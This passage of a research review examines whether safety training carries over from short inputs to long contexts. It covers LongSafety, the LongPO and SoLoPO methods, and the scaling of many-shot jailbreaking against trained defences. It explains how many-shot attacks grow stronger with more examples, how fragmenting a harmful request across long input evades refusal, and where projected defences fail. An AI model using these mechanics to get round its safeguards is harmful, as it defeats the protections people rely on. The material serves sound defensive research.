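Even those 4 to 5 points are uncertain, because Huang and colleagues give no error bars. If the roughly 1,200 questions were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two models scoring near 50 per cent would be about 4 points. Both copies answered the same questions, which should narrow the margin, but 216 of the questions cover only 108 crimes in 41 novels, so they are not really independent. A second training run might also give a different score. Both models moved in the same direction, which makes a real difference more likely.

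#### Where the long texts helped

The overall difference hides large differences between types of task:

| Type of task | Llama, shortened | Llama, full | Qwen, shortened | Qwen, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document (4 tasks) | 49.8 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Several documents (3 tasks) | 68.3 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Hidden sentences (2 tasks) | 29.5 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Many-shot attack (1 task) | 41.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |

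For Llama, the many-shot task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 points. This makes sense because the shortened version keeps only the last dialogue, and a model can't learn to resist a long run of bad examples if its training data never contains one. Qwen already resisted the attack 80 per cent of the time before training, so it had little room to improve on that task, and its advantage came from the document tasks.

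On the hidden-sentence tasks, both models did worse when trained with the long texts than without them. This is unexpected, since the questions in the shortened examples refer to a sentence that has been removed. Qwen's score on these tasks also fell in all four mixed runs, from 56.8 to between 40.5 and 47.6, so the general long data or the fine-tuning itself may be the cause.

The long texts helped most on the short attacks, where the full set scored 20 points higher than the shortened set for Llama and 21 points higher for Qwen. If long examples helped only by covering lengths missing from a model's earlier training, they should have made little difference here. Perhaps they teach a model to pick out a harmful request from the material around it, which would also help with a short prompt that disguises one. Huang and colleagues did not test this. The attack score is also unstable. When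 they trained Llama on LongSafety alone, the score was 27.6 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 34.9 with 64,000 and 17.7 with 128,000.

Those three runs offer some support for longer examples. Llama's safe-response score rose from 50.6 with the 32,000-token limit to 51.9 with 64,000 and 56.9 with 128,000. But the runs tested only one model, with one reported result for each limit, and other changes had effects of similar size. Replacing half of the LongSafety data with LongAlign raised Llama's score by 3.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.8.

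#### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments did not include a run on LongAlign alone, so we can't tell exactly how much of the shortened set's gain came from general practice with long texts, though the HH-RLHF runs suggest it was a small part. There was also no run on the shortened set alone, so it is unclear whether short safety examples would work as well in a model that gets no long training alongside them.

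The comparison also covers only two extremes, no text and the full long text. Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that a page or two of relevant text would be enough, but this comparison can't test that. Training with the same questions and answers on texts of 0, 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens would show where the benefit starts to level off.

### Evidence from other training work

Research on general ability gives some reason to expect training on short examples to work well on long inputs. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes a model already pretrained extensively on long texts. Fine-tuning it on short conversations alone gave strong results on long tasks, and adding even 1 per cent of synthetic long examples made the results worse. The paper suggests that earlier work may have found such examples useful because its models had too little earlier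 training on long texts. If the same is true of safety, the benefit of LongSafety may depend on how well a model already handles long inputs, and a recent model with a million-token window might need fewer long examples than Llama-3.1-8B did.

*Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) uses a control much like Huang and colleagues' shortened set, training on instructions without their long texts. For one kind of synthetic data, putting the texts back did not improve results further. The paper also reports that a model trained on shorter texts generalised well to longer ones. Both studies measured whether models gave good answers, though, and a model could still answer well at a new length but no longer answer safely.

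One safety experiment suggests that longer prompts do not help merely by being long. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with a reward from a safety classifier, with and without 1,970 extra prompts of up to 1,000 words. The trained model's harmfulness score was 0.03 without the extra prompts and 0.05 with them, compared with about 0.16 for the original model. The extra prompts were general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia passages, and they were far shorter than LongSafety's texts. The result is therefore evidence against padding a safety dataset with unrelated long material, but it has little bearing on long examples that contain a real safety problem.

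At least one recent developer still keeps safety data short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the fine-tuning mixture for a teacher model used in Beam's training. Safety examples, which include direct requests, jailbreaks and over-refusal cases, make up 1.62 per cent of the examples but only 0.18 per cent of the tokens. Questions about long inputs, of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, make up 3.78 per cent of the examples and 8.56 per cent of the tokens, so they are on average about twenty times as long as the safety examples. A similar mixture did little for Llama and Qwen when the short safety data was HH-RLHF or BeaverTails. However, the figures cover only one stage of Beam's training, and safety data in the reinforcement-learning stage could be longer.

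No other group appears to have repeated the comparison between long and shortened examples or published a successor to LongSafety on a similar scale. Huang and colleagues presented the work at a security workshop in August 2025 and put their trained models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, so others could test them without repeating the training. Later papers have mostly used the work as background or left it out. Fu and colleagues cite LongSafetyBench as evidence that safety declines on long inputs. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence with two that rely on training, but not with LongSafety.

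Long safety data also remains largely artificial. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, builds its long test items by placing samples from existing safety benchmarks inside Wikipedia text, much as Huang and colleagues hide harmful sentences in longer documents. Such items are easy to produce and control. The Wikipedia text is sometimes random and sometimes related to the sample. The researchers removed any passage that a guard model marked unsafe, so that the surrounding text would not affect whether an item counts as harmful. In a real contract or case file, however, the surrounding pages may determine whether a request is harmful.

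## Can behaviour learned on short inputs be carried over to long ones?

Long safety examples are expensive to collect and check, but a model that already behaves well on short inputs might supply its own. A developer can show the model only the relevant page of a long document, record its answer, and then train it to give that answer when it sees the whole document. Two training methods based on this, LongPO and SoLoPO, improved models' answers to questions about long texts, but neither paper tested refusals or any other safety behaviour. Some developers of models with long windows also report that post-training on short data carries over to long inputs, but their evidence is also about capability rather than safety.

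### A contract with one decisive clause

Suppose a supplier's contract runs to 90,000 tokens, and one clause forbids the supplier from sharing customer records without written consent. An employee asks whether he may send the records to a marketing partner. The model answers no when given only that clause but yes when given the whole contract, perhaps because many other clauses encourage cooperation with partners.

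These two answers form a training pair in which "no" is preferred and "yes" is rejected. Nobody has to read 90,000 tokens to decide which is better, because the clause alone determines the answer. The same procedure could in principle produce safety examples. If the employee asked for an email sending the records to the partner, the model might decline after reading only the clause but write the email after reading the whole contract.

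### The preference-optimisation loss

A standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training began. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* on input *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability that the reference gives. The difference between their logarithms is:

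g(*y*) = log π(*y*|*x*) − log π₀(*y*|*x*)

For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the loss on one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (g(*y*⁺) − g(*y*⁻)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so g is zero for both responses and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

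To put invented numbers on the contract example, suppose the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 90 per cent when it reads the clause alone, but only 30 per cent when it reads the whole contract. "Yes" gets the rest. Ordinary DPO on the whole contract would use the 30/70 split as its reference, and so keep the model close to behaviour that is mostly wrong.

### LongPO: the short answer as the reference

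Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, take the reference probabilities from the short input instead:

g(*y*) = log π(*y*|long input) − log π₀(*y*|short input)

They derive this from a penalty on the divergence between the trained model's responses to the long input and the original model's responses to the short one. In the contract example, g starts at log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, for "no" and at log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, for "yes". With β at 0.1, the value used in the paper, the loss starts at 0.86. It falls to 0.69 when the model is as likely to give each answer from the whole contract as it was from the clause alone.

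Chen and colleagues had the model make its own training pairs. They began with books, scientific papers and code of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and took up to four random chunks of at most 32,000 tokens from each document. The model wrote questions about a chunk, then answered one of them twice, first from the chunk and then from the whole document. They treated the answer from the chunk as the preferred response without checking that it was better. The training loss also included next-token prediction on the long text and the preferred answers, which made training faster and more stable.

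Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 45,000 such samples at up to 128,000 tokens, then used the resulting model to generate data for further training at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The table compares their models on three tests. ∞Bench covers question answering and summarisation on texts of over 100,000 tokens. RULER consists of synthetic retrieval and question-answering tasks of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In LongBench-Chat, GPT-4 grades how well a model follows instructions on inputs of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

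| Model and training | ∞Bench | RULER | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred answers | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| LongPO, 128,000 tokens | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |
| LongPO, 512,000 tokens | 41.2 | 86.6 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 27.1 | 72.2 | 5.80 |
| LongPO, 128,000 tokens | 40.5 | 81.6 | 5.75 |

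Mistral gained 25 points on ∞Bench, but the test inputs were far longer than the original model's 32,000-token window. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced 16 of those points. Of the three benchmarks, LongBench-Chat is the closest to a test of general behaviour, and Qwen did not improve on it.

LongPO mostly preserved the models' abilities on short inputs. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral's score rose from 59.2 to 60.0 and Qwen's fell from 74.3 to 73.6. Plain fine-tuning and ordinary DPO considerably lowered Mistral's short-input scores. However, fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times higher than LongPO's, which could explain some of the drop.

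The method saves human labour but still needs a lot of computation. Training with a context length of 128,000 tokens ran at 4,401 tokens per second on eight A800 processors. At that speed, one pass over Mistral's 45,000 samples would take roughly 8 to 15 days, depending on document length.

### SoLoPO: learn on the short input, then match the long one

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, reduce this cost by splitting the problem in two. Let r(*x*, *y*) be the reward that preference optimisation implicitly assigns to response *y* on input *x*. In DPO, it rises with the response's probability relative to the reference. The model should give the preferred response a higher reward than the rejected one on the long input, and that gap is the sum of three differences:

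r(long, *y*⁺) − r(long, *y*⁻) = (r(long, *y*⁺) − r(short, *y*⁺)) + (r(short, *y*⁺) − r(short, *y*⁻)) + (r(short, *y*⁻) − r(long, *y*⁻))

The middle difference is the one that ordinary preference learning trains on the short input. The other two are zero if each response earns the same reward at both lengths. Sun and colleagues prove that a loss on short inputs plus a penalty for mismatched rewards sets an upper limit on the long-input loss. The proof assumes that the better response is at least as easy to recognise from the short input as from the long one.

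In practice, they match rewards only for the preferred response. For DPO, the training loss becomes:

loss = preference loss on the short input + α × |β log π(*y*⁺|short) − β log π(*y*⁺|long)|

The constant α sets the weight of the matching. In the contract example, the expression between the bars starts at 0.1 × log(0.9/0.3), or 0.11, and reaches zero when "no" is equally likely at both lengths. The model could also bring it to zero by getting worse at reading the clause on its own, but the preference loss on the short input discourages that.

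Leaving out the rejected response saves computation, but the proof no longer strictly applies. In a safety pair, the rejected response would be the harmful one, so a developer would want to confirm that it becomes less likely on long inputs. Sun and colleagues checked this for their question-answering data in a run with another preference loss, ORPO. Matching only the chosen response made the rejected answers less likely on long inputs than matching both responses did.

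#### Results up to and beyond the training length

Sun and colleagues built their training data from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The short inputs contain only the relevant documents and average 1,100 tokens, while the long ones add unrelated documents and average 7,500. The model answered each question 32 times from the short input, and the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 5,000 examples. Unlike LongPO, the method therefore starts from answers that have been checked against the known solution.

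The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B. LongBench uses real documents, limited to 32,000 tokens. The RULER column covers only question answering at 32,000 tokens. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions on texts that can exceed 128,000 words.

| Training | LongBench | RULER at 32,000 | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.4 | 34.6 | 29.3 |
| DPO on short inputs | 43.2 | 46.9 | 25.5 |
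| DPO on long inputs | 46.9 | 53.2 | 29.7 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 57.7 | 35.2 |
| LongPO, published model | 32.9 | 36.3 | 33.3 |
| LongPO, retrained on SoLoPO's data | 43.7 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

Training on short inputs alone achieved about two thirds of SoLoPO's gain on LongBench and half of its gain on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues got a similar share of their safety gain from shortened examples. On LongBench v2, however, the score of the model trained only on short inputs fell to 25.5 per cent, about what would be expected from guessing among four options. A second preference loss, SimPO, had a similar result, while ORPO left the score unchanged. Training on short inputs can therefore help on inputs several times longer and still fail on much longer ones.

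SoLoPO beat ordinary DPO on long inputs by less than a point on LongBench, but its advantage grew as the texts got longer. The larger gains reported over ORPO may be unreliable, because the paper's LongBench scores for ordinary ORPO on Qwen2.5-7B are identical to those for supervised fine-tuning on every task, which suggests a copying error. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the scores differ, SoLoPO beat ORPO on long inputs by only 0.9 points on LongBench and 2.4 on RULER's questions.

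LongPO did worse when Sun and colleagues retested it than in its original results. The published Qwen model trained with LongPO scored slightly below the same model without that training on LongBench, and only 4 points above it on LongBench v2. Sun and colleagues were comparing LongPO with their own method, and most of their tests use texts much shorter than the 128,000 tokens LongPO was designed for. They suspect that LongPO does worse because it assumes, without checking, that the answer from the short input is better.

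SoLoPO takes less time and memory than ordinary preference training on the same long inputs. Ordinary training processes the long input twice, once with each response, while SoLoPO processes it once and the short input twice. With ORPO on four A100 processors and inputs of 8,000 tokens, SoLoPO cut training time from 145 minutes to 84. The ordinary method ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens, but SoLoPO still worked at 19,000. Sun and colleagues estimate that the saving disappears if the short input is more than about 71 per cent as long as the long one.

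### Why better reading is not the same as safety

None of the benchmarks in the two papers measures whether a model declines harmful requests. They cover question answering, retrieval, summarising, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. LongPO's training data may also have contained few refusals to carry over to long inputs, because Chen and colleagues filtered out "censored" responses, which probably means refusals.

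A model that gets better at reading long texts could become safer, because it might find a clause that forbids an action, or less safe, because it might find and carry out a harmful request it would otherwise have missed. Fu and colleagues' scoring counted a missed harmful request as safe, so training that improved a model's reading could lower its safety score.

A safety version of either method would be fairly easy to build for some cases, such as those of Lu and colleagues. A model's safe answer to the instruction alone could be the preferred response, and its unsafe answer with the document attached the rejected one. The model would copy its mistakes on short inputs, though, unless someone filtered them out. The training set would also need harmless requests about the same documents, or the model might learn to refuse whenever it sees a long text on a sensitive subject.

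### When no excerpt settles the answer

Both methods need a short excerpt that contains everything relevant to the right answer, but LongPO does not ensure this. The model writes each question from a chunk, so the chunk will normally contain an answer, though another part of the document may change it. If an amendment at the end of the contract allowed the supplier to share records with named partners, the model would still answer "no" from the original clause. Training on that pair would teach it to overlook the amendment.

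The excerpt can combine passages from different parts of the long input. SoLoPO's short inputs bring together several documents, and a developer could in principle gather scattered pieces of a harmful request in the same way. But someone has to know which pieces belong together, and a real case file or chat history doesn't come with that information as the MuSiQue dataset does.

LongPO can train the wrong behaviour if the short excerpt leaves out what makes a request harmful. Suppose a user splits a request for a dangerous procedure into harmless-looking fragments spread across 60,000 tokens, as in the harder condition of Fu and colleagues' study. A model that sees only one fragment has no reason to refuse, so LongPO would treat its helpful answer as the preferred response. If the model recognised the pattern in the full input and refused, LongPO would treat that refusal as the rejected response.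 The same thing could happen in a conversation that moves towards a forbidden subject in small steps, if the excerpt is only the latest message.

Over-refusal could also carry over from short inputs to long ones. A violent page from a crime novel might lead a model to decline a question it would answer if the input showed that the text was fiction.

RULER's aggregation tasks, in which a model has to find the frequent words in a text, give a rough idea of how LongPO performs when no excerpt is enough to answer the question. Chen and colleagues left these tasks out of their main averages because current models have trouble counting words at any length. In their full results, the Mistral model trained at 128,000 tokens scored 88 on aggregation with inputs of 4,000 tokens but 47 with inputs of 128,000, while its retrieval score fell only from 99 to 91. Further training at up to 512,000 tokens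 raised its retrieval score on 128,000-token inputs to 94, but its aggregation score was still only 45. LongPO raised Qwen's aggregation score at that length from 28 to 50, which is still low.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SoLoPO becomes almost identical to ordinary preference optimisation when a task requires the whole input, as translating a long document does, because the short and long inputs are then the same. Judging whether a long conversation has turned into manipulation may be more like translating a document than finding one clause in it. The methods seem much better suited to a harmful question attached to a harmless document, or to a many-shot attack, because in both cases the final request alone justifies a refusal.

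A later method trains the model to choose its own excerpt. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes models that select evidence from a document, summarise it and then answer, with rewards for the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning starts with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, then moves to 64,000 and 128,000. For a safety task, such a model would still have to recognise that passages which look harmless on their own are, taken together, evidence of something harmful.

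### Developers who rely on short post-training

*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is an early report that preference training on short inputs carries over to long ones. It describes three models with context windows of up to one million tokens. The team fine-tuned them first on examples of up to 32,768 tokens, then on a mixture of short and long examples of up to 262,144 tokens. For the preference stage, the team used a method similar to DPO and reused pairs of up to 8,192 tokens from other Qwen2.5 models.

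After preference training on short inputs, LongBench-Chat scores rose from 7.32 to 8.08 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 8.56 to 8.76 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 7.60 to 8.34 for Qwen2.5-Turbo. Yang and colleagues conclude that short preference training generalises well to long tasks. Since the models had already been fine-tuned on long inputs, the result doesn't show that post-training can use short inputs throughout. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare short preference pairs with long ones, and their test inputs reached only a tenth of the million-token window. Their evaluations cover long-text tasks, general ability, coding and instruction following, but not safety.

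Yang and colleagues also extended models to longer inputs with no further training. Attention depends partly on the distance between tokens, and models do badly at distances absent from their training. The team split the input into chunks, renumbered the positions so that no distance exceeded the trained range, and adjusted how sharply the model focuses its attention. On LV-Eval, a question-answering test, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's score at 256,000 tokens from 2.4 to 45.2, although the model had been trained only up to 32,000. If refusals fail on long inputs because the distances are unfamiliar, the same changes might restore them. A developer could test this with little effort by running a safety benchmark with and without the changes.

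Later developers disagree about how much post-training on long inputs a model needs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports no significant gain from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on command-line tasks at 65,536 tokens. Most of the recorded runs fitted within 32,768 tokens, and the longer ones tended to be noisy and less informative. That is a sensible reason to cut long runs from capability data, but cutting them from safety data could remove the runs in which an agent is most likely to have lost track of its instructions.

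Xu and colleagues take the opposite view in their work on Apertus 1.5. They argue that fine-tuning on short inputs biases attention towards nearby text and makes the model worse at retrieving information from far back in the input, where a deployer's standing instructions often are. They therefore added a stage of fine-tuning at the model's full context length. Long text made up only 1.0 per cent of the tokens in that stage, compared with 30.3 per cent for long audio and visual data. The long text consisted of synthetic tasks with checkable answers, so any ordinary safety dialogues in the text data would have been short.

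Benchmark scores may also miss changes in behaviour that depend on training length. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers tried response limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens during reinforcement learning for both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. The limit barely affected evaluation scores. But in an internal demo, the developers noticed undesirable behaviour from the smaller model trained with the longer limit and from the larger model trained with the shorter one, so they chose 8,000 tokens for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger. These limits apply to the model's output rather than its input, but a developer who checks only reading and reasoning scores after short post-training could still overlook a similar change in how the model refuses.

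## Does training against prompts full of bad examples hold at every length?

Training against many-shot attacks makes them harder, but nobody has shown that it stops them at every length. Developers usually train the model on prompts full of examples of an assistant misbehaving, each followed by a safe answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that attacks still succeeded after this training but needed more examples. Meta claimed in the same year to have neutralised attacks containing 256 examples, and a 2025 study of one small model reported that training had largely removed the effect of adding more examples. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers trained and tested at different lengths.

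### Why a higher starting point only delays failure

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured a model's resistance as −log *P*, the negative log-likelihood, where *P* is the probability the model gives to a particular bad answer. This is 0.7 when *P* is one in two and 6.9 when *P* is one in a thousand. It can detect changes that a count of failures would miss. If extra examples raise *P* from one in a million to one in ten thousand, resistance falls from 13.8 to 9.2, but a tester who samples a few hundred responses will probably see no failures either way.

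As the number of examples *n* grew, resistance fell along a power law:

resistance = *C* × *n*⁻ᵃ + *K*

The constant *C* sets the starting level, the exponent *a* sets how fast resistance falls, and *K* is a floor that resistance approaches but never crosses. When *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Anil and colleagues saw this pattern on every kind of bad behaviour they tested in Claude 2.0, and on questions about malign personality traits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

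If *K* is zero and a model fails once its resistance drops to some threshold, it fails at *n* = (*C* ÷ threshold)^(1/*a*). The table gives *n* for some invented values.

| *C*, as a multiple of the threshold | *a* | Examples at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 0 | Never |

When *a* is 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples an attack needs. Halving *a* squares that number. Training that only raises *C* therefore makes the attack require more examples, which an attacker can supply with a larger context window.

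Current context windows leave a lot of room for that. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held 256 examples, the most they tested, each example took about 270 tokens, and a million-token window would hold about 3,700. To last through 3,700 examples, a model would need a *C* about 61 times the threshold if *a* is 0.5, but only about 8 times the threshold if *a* is 0.25.

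Anil and colleagues accept that raising *C* might still be enough for a model with a limited context window, since a modest increase in the logarithm of *C* multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs. But they worry that an attacker can combine many examples with other techniques that lower *C* again. They also found that *a* was larger in the larger models of the Claude 2.0 family, so a defence that works for a small model may not be enough for a larger one.

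Training could also raise *K*. If the floor sat above the threshold, the attack would fail at any length, whatever the value of *a*.

### Training that raised C and left a unchanged

Anil and colleagues first measured how resistance to many-shot prompts changed during ordinary safety training, which included no such prompts. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made a bad answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither reduced the exponent, so each additional example still weakened the model's resistance as much as before.

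They then trained on many-shot prompts directly. The fine-tuning set paired harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful example answers in every combination, but the final answer was always a good one. They included the harmless combinations to preserve the model's ability to use long prompts. The training prompts had 1 to 10 examples, and the test prompts had up to 30. Again *C* rose, and *a* stayed about the same.

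Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual harmful requests with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A preference model, which scores responses, penalised the harmful ones. Increasing many-shot prompts to as much as half of the training mixture made no qualitative difference. *K* did not change significantly in any of these experiments either.

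According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the fine-tuning "merely delayed" the attack. One change to the prompt did better against an attack with 205 examples. A written warning before and after the user's text cut the success rate from 61 to 2 per cent, while placing 20 sample refusals before the text cut it only to 54 per cent. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warning made the model worse in ordinary use.

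"Many-shot Jailbreaking" suggests why *a* might be hard to reduce. Claude 2.0's underlying pretrained model followed the same kind of power law on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, as the prompt gained examples. A simplified mathematical model in which one component averages information over all the examples also produced a power law. If a model uses the same mechanism to learn a user's filing system from fifty samples and to copy fifty bad answers, training that weakens the copying could also weaken the useful learning.

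*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a different theory, in which a model assigns odds to several explanations of its prompt and updates them with each example. Suppose, for illustration, that every bad example doubles the odds that the text comes from a badly behaved assistant. A model that starts at odds of one to a thousand reaches even odds after about 10 examples. If safety training lowers the starting odds a thousandfold, to one to a million, it takes about 20, so an attacker needs only about ten more examples.

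Arora and colleagues fitted this theory to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They found that post-training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not reduce how readily the model learned it from examples. In very small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning also changed the starting probabilities much more than the model's knowledge of each pattern, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted pattern.

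### Meta's claim about 256 examples

The Llama 3.1 8B result seems to conflict with Meta's own claim to have defended the Llama 3 family against this attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on examples in which safe behaviour follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta reports that this neutralised attacks of up to 256 examples, with little or no effect on over-refusal and most measures of helpfulness.

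The claim is hard to assess because Meta's passage on the method doesn't give the number or length of the training examples, or show how the failure rate changes with the number of bad examples in the prompt. The published claim is consistent with a large enough increase in *C*, which would make 256 examples harmless but leave 1,000 effective, and with a fall in *a*, which might protect the whole window.

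Meta's test was also internal, and the company acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. Each test prompt ended with a request unrelated to the earlier exchanges. Anil and colleagues found that this mismatch can make the attack fail or leave it just as effective, depending on how varied the examples are. The difficulty of Meta's test therefore depends on examples that nobody outside the company has seen. Meta also didn't measure over-refusal on many-shot prompts, because it had no set of harmless ones that looked suspicious, so its reassurance about over-refusal comes from other kinds of prompt.

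However, in outside tests reported in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues found that attacks with 64 examples succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the family. Meta's published safety scores are for its 405-billion-parameter model, and the company notes that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion ones to reach similar safety. The defence may have worked on the large model but not on the small one, or Meta's test may have been easier.

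### A flatter curve in one small model

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) provides the main published evidence that training can change *a*. It contradicts Anil's earlier study but is not fully independent of it, because Panickssery co-authored both. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the same Llama-3.1-8B, after Meta's safety training, and fine-tuned it for one pass over about 4,000 examples.

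Each attack prompt in this training set contained either 8 to 49 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions or 8 to 65 examples of an assistant insulting the user, and ended with an appropriate answer. The model learned only from that final answer. Ackerman and Panickssery mixed in ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles to protect the model's other abilities.

The researchers combined the training with input sanitisation. Special markers in a chat model's input show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The model's host can strip these markers from whatever a user submits, which makes invented exchanges look less like real ones. Attackers can use substitutes, so half of the attack prompts in training had the standard markers and half had made-up ones.

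Ackerman and Panickssery tested 100 prompts from each of four sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table shows the percentage of appropriate answers when the prompts contained 48 bad examples, or 28 for the third set.

| Test set | Original model | Original, sanitised input | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, sanitised input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 (same source as training) | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
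| Harmful requests 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults (same source as training) | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the second judge, gave similar scores, except that it approved 46 per cent of the original model's answers to sanitised insult prompts.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the failures, including on two sets not used in training. Sanitisation alone worked as well on harmful requests but much worse on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation worked partly because a model this small can't interpret unfamiliar markers, and they expect it to help less in larger models. Anil and colleagues' results support that suspicion, since changing the markers for Claude 2.0 barely affected *a* and, if anything, made the attack more effective.

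A success rate at one length doesn't show which part of the curve has moved, so the slopes matter more. Each slope below is the change in the logarithm of resistance when the number of bad examples doubles, so a negative slope means resistance falls as bad examples are added.

| Test set | Original, sanitised input | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, sanitised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
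| Harmful requests 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

After fine-tuning, adding more bad examples no longer weakened the model's resistance on three of the four sets. On some of those three, it made a bad answer slightly less likely, perhaps because the model had learned to treat a run of bad examples as a warning. Resistance still fell on the first set, at half the rate before fine-tuning or slightly more. That set came from the same source as the training data, so unfamiliar material can't explain the drop.

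A flatter line could come from a higher floor, *K*, rather than a smaller *a*. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines, which leave out *K*, and a higher *K* would also make the curve look flatter over a short range of lengths. Either change would leave an attacker worse off, but they would lead to different predictions for longer prompts.

They also tried adding a signal to the model's internal activations to help it tell its own words from a user's, but this either had no effect or disrupted normal behaviour as well. Training the model to predict some of the invented assistant's bad answers flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they dropped this method because the model might have been learning to produce such answers.

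#### What the training cost

If many-shot attacks and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism, fine-tuning should have made this model worse at learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested that with a task in which the model saw up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each paired with a string of the words "evens" and "odds", and had to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is only weak evidence against Anil and colleagues' worry, because the training data included similar puzzles.

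Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal. On OR-Bench, which tests models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests than the original did, and at least as many of 200 harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. Its style also got slightly worse. In long everyday conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's answers 53 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22 per cent.

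Neither this study nor Meta's covers the harmless prompts that most resemble an attack. A content moderator might give a model fifty labeled abusive messages and ask it to label one more. A researcher might supply a long transcript of a badly behaved chatbot and ask what went wrong. A model trained to distrust long runs of bad examples could well refuse both, and a test of single requests would not reveal those refusals.

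Other safety training has had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues also tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that train models against attacks spread over several turns. These cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5 per cent to 28 and 25 per cent respectively, but MUSE raised over-refusal on the XSTest test from 9 to 28 per cent. Chen and colleagues label the attack results as coming from prompts with 32 examples, but the prompt length is uncertain because the 39.5 per cent they list there for an undefended Qwen model is the figure they report elsewhere for 256 examples.

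### A projected failure well inside the context window

Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated the fine-tuned model's curve on the first set of harmful requests and estimated that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this reassuring because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of that length.

But the context window is much larger than that. Meta's report includes retrieval tests of the Llama 3 models at up to 128,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues ran their safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B at the same length. The projected failure comes about a quarter of the way into that window, so if the estimate is right, the defence fails on prompts that the model can accept.

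The estimate is very uncertain, though. The study tested the model on at most 48 examples. Extending a straight line from the published starting level, with the margin of error on the slope, puts the failure anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples. At the 125 tokens per example that the estimate implies, 200 examples would fit easily into the window, but 2,200 would not.

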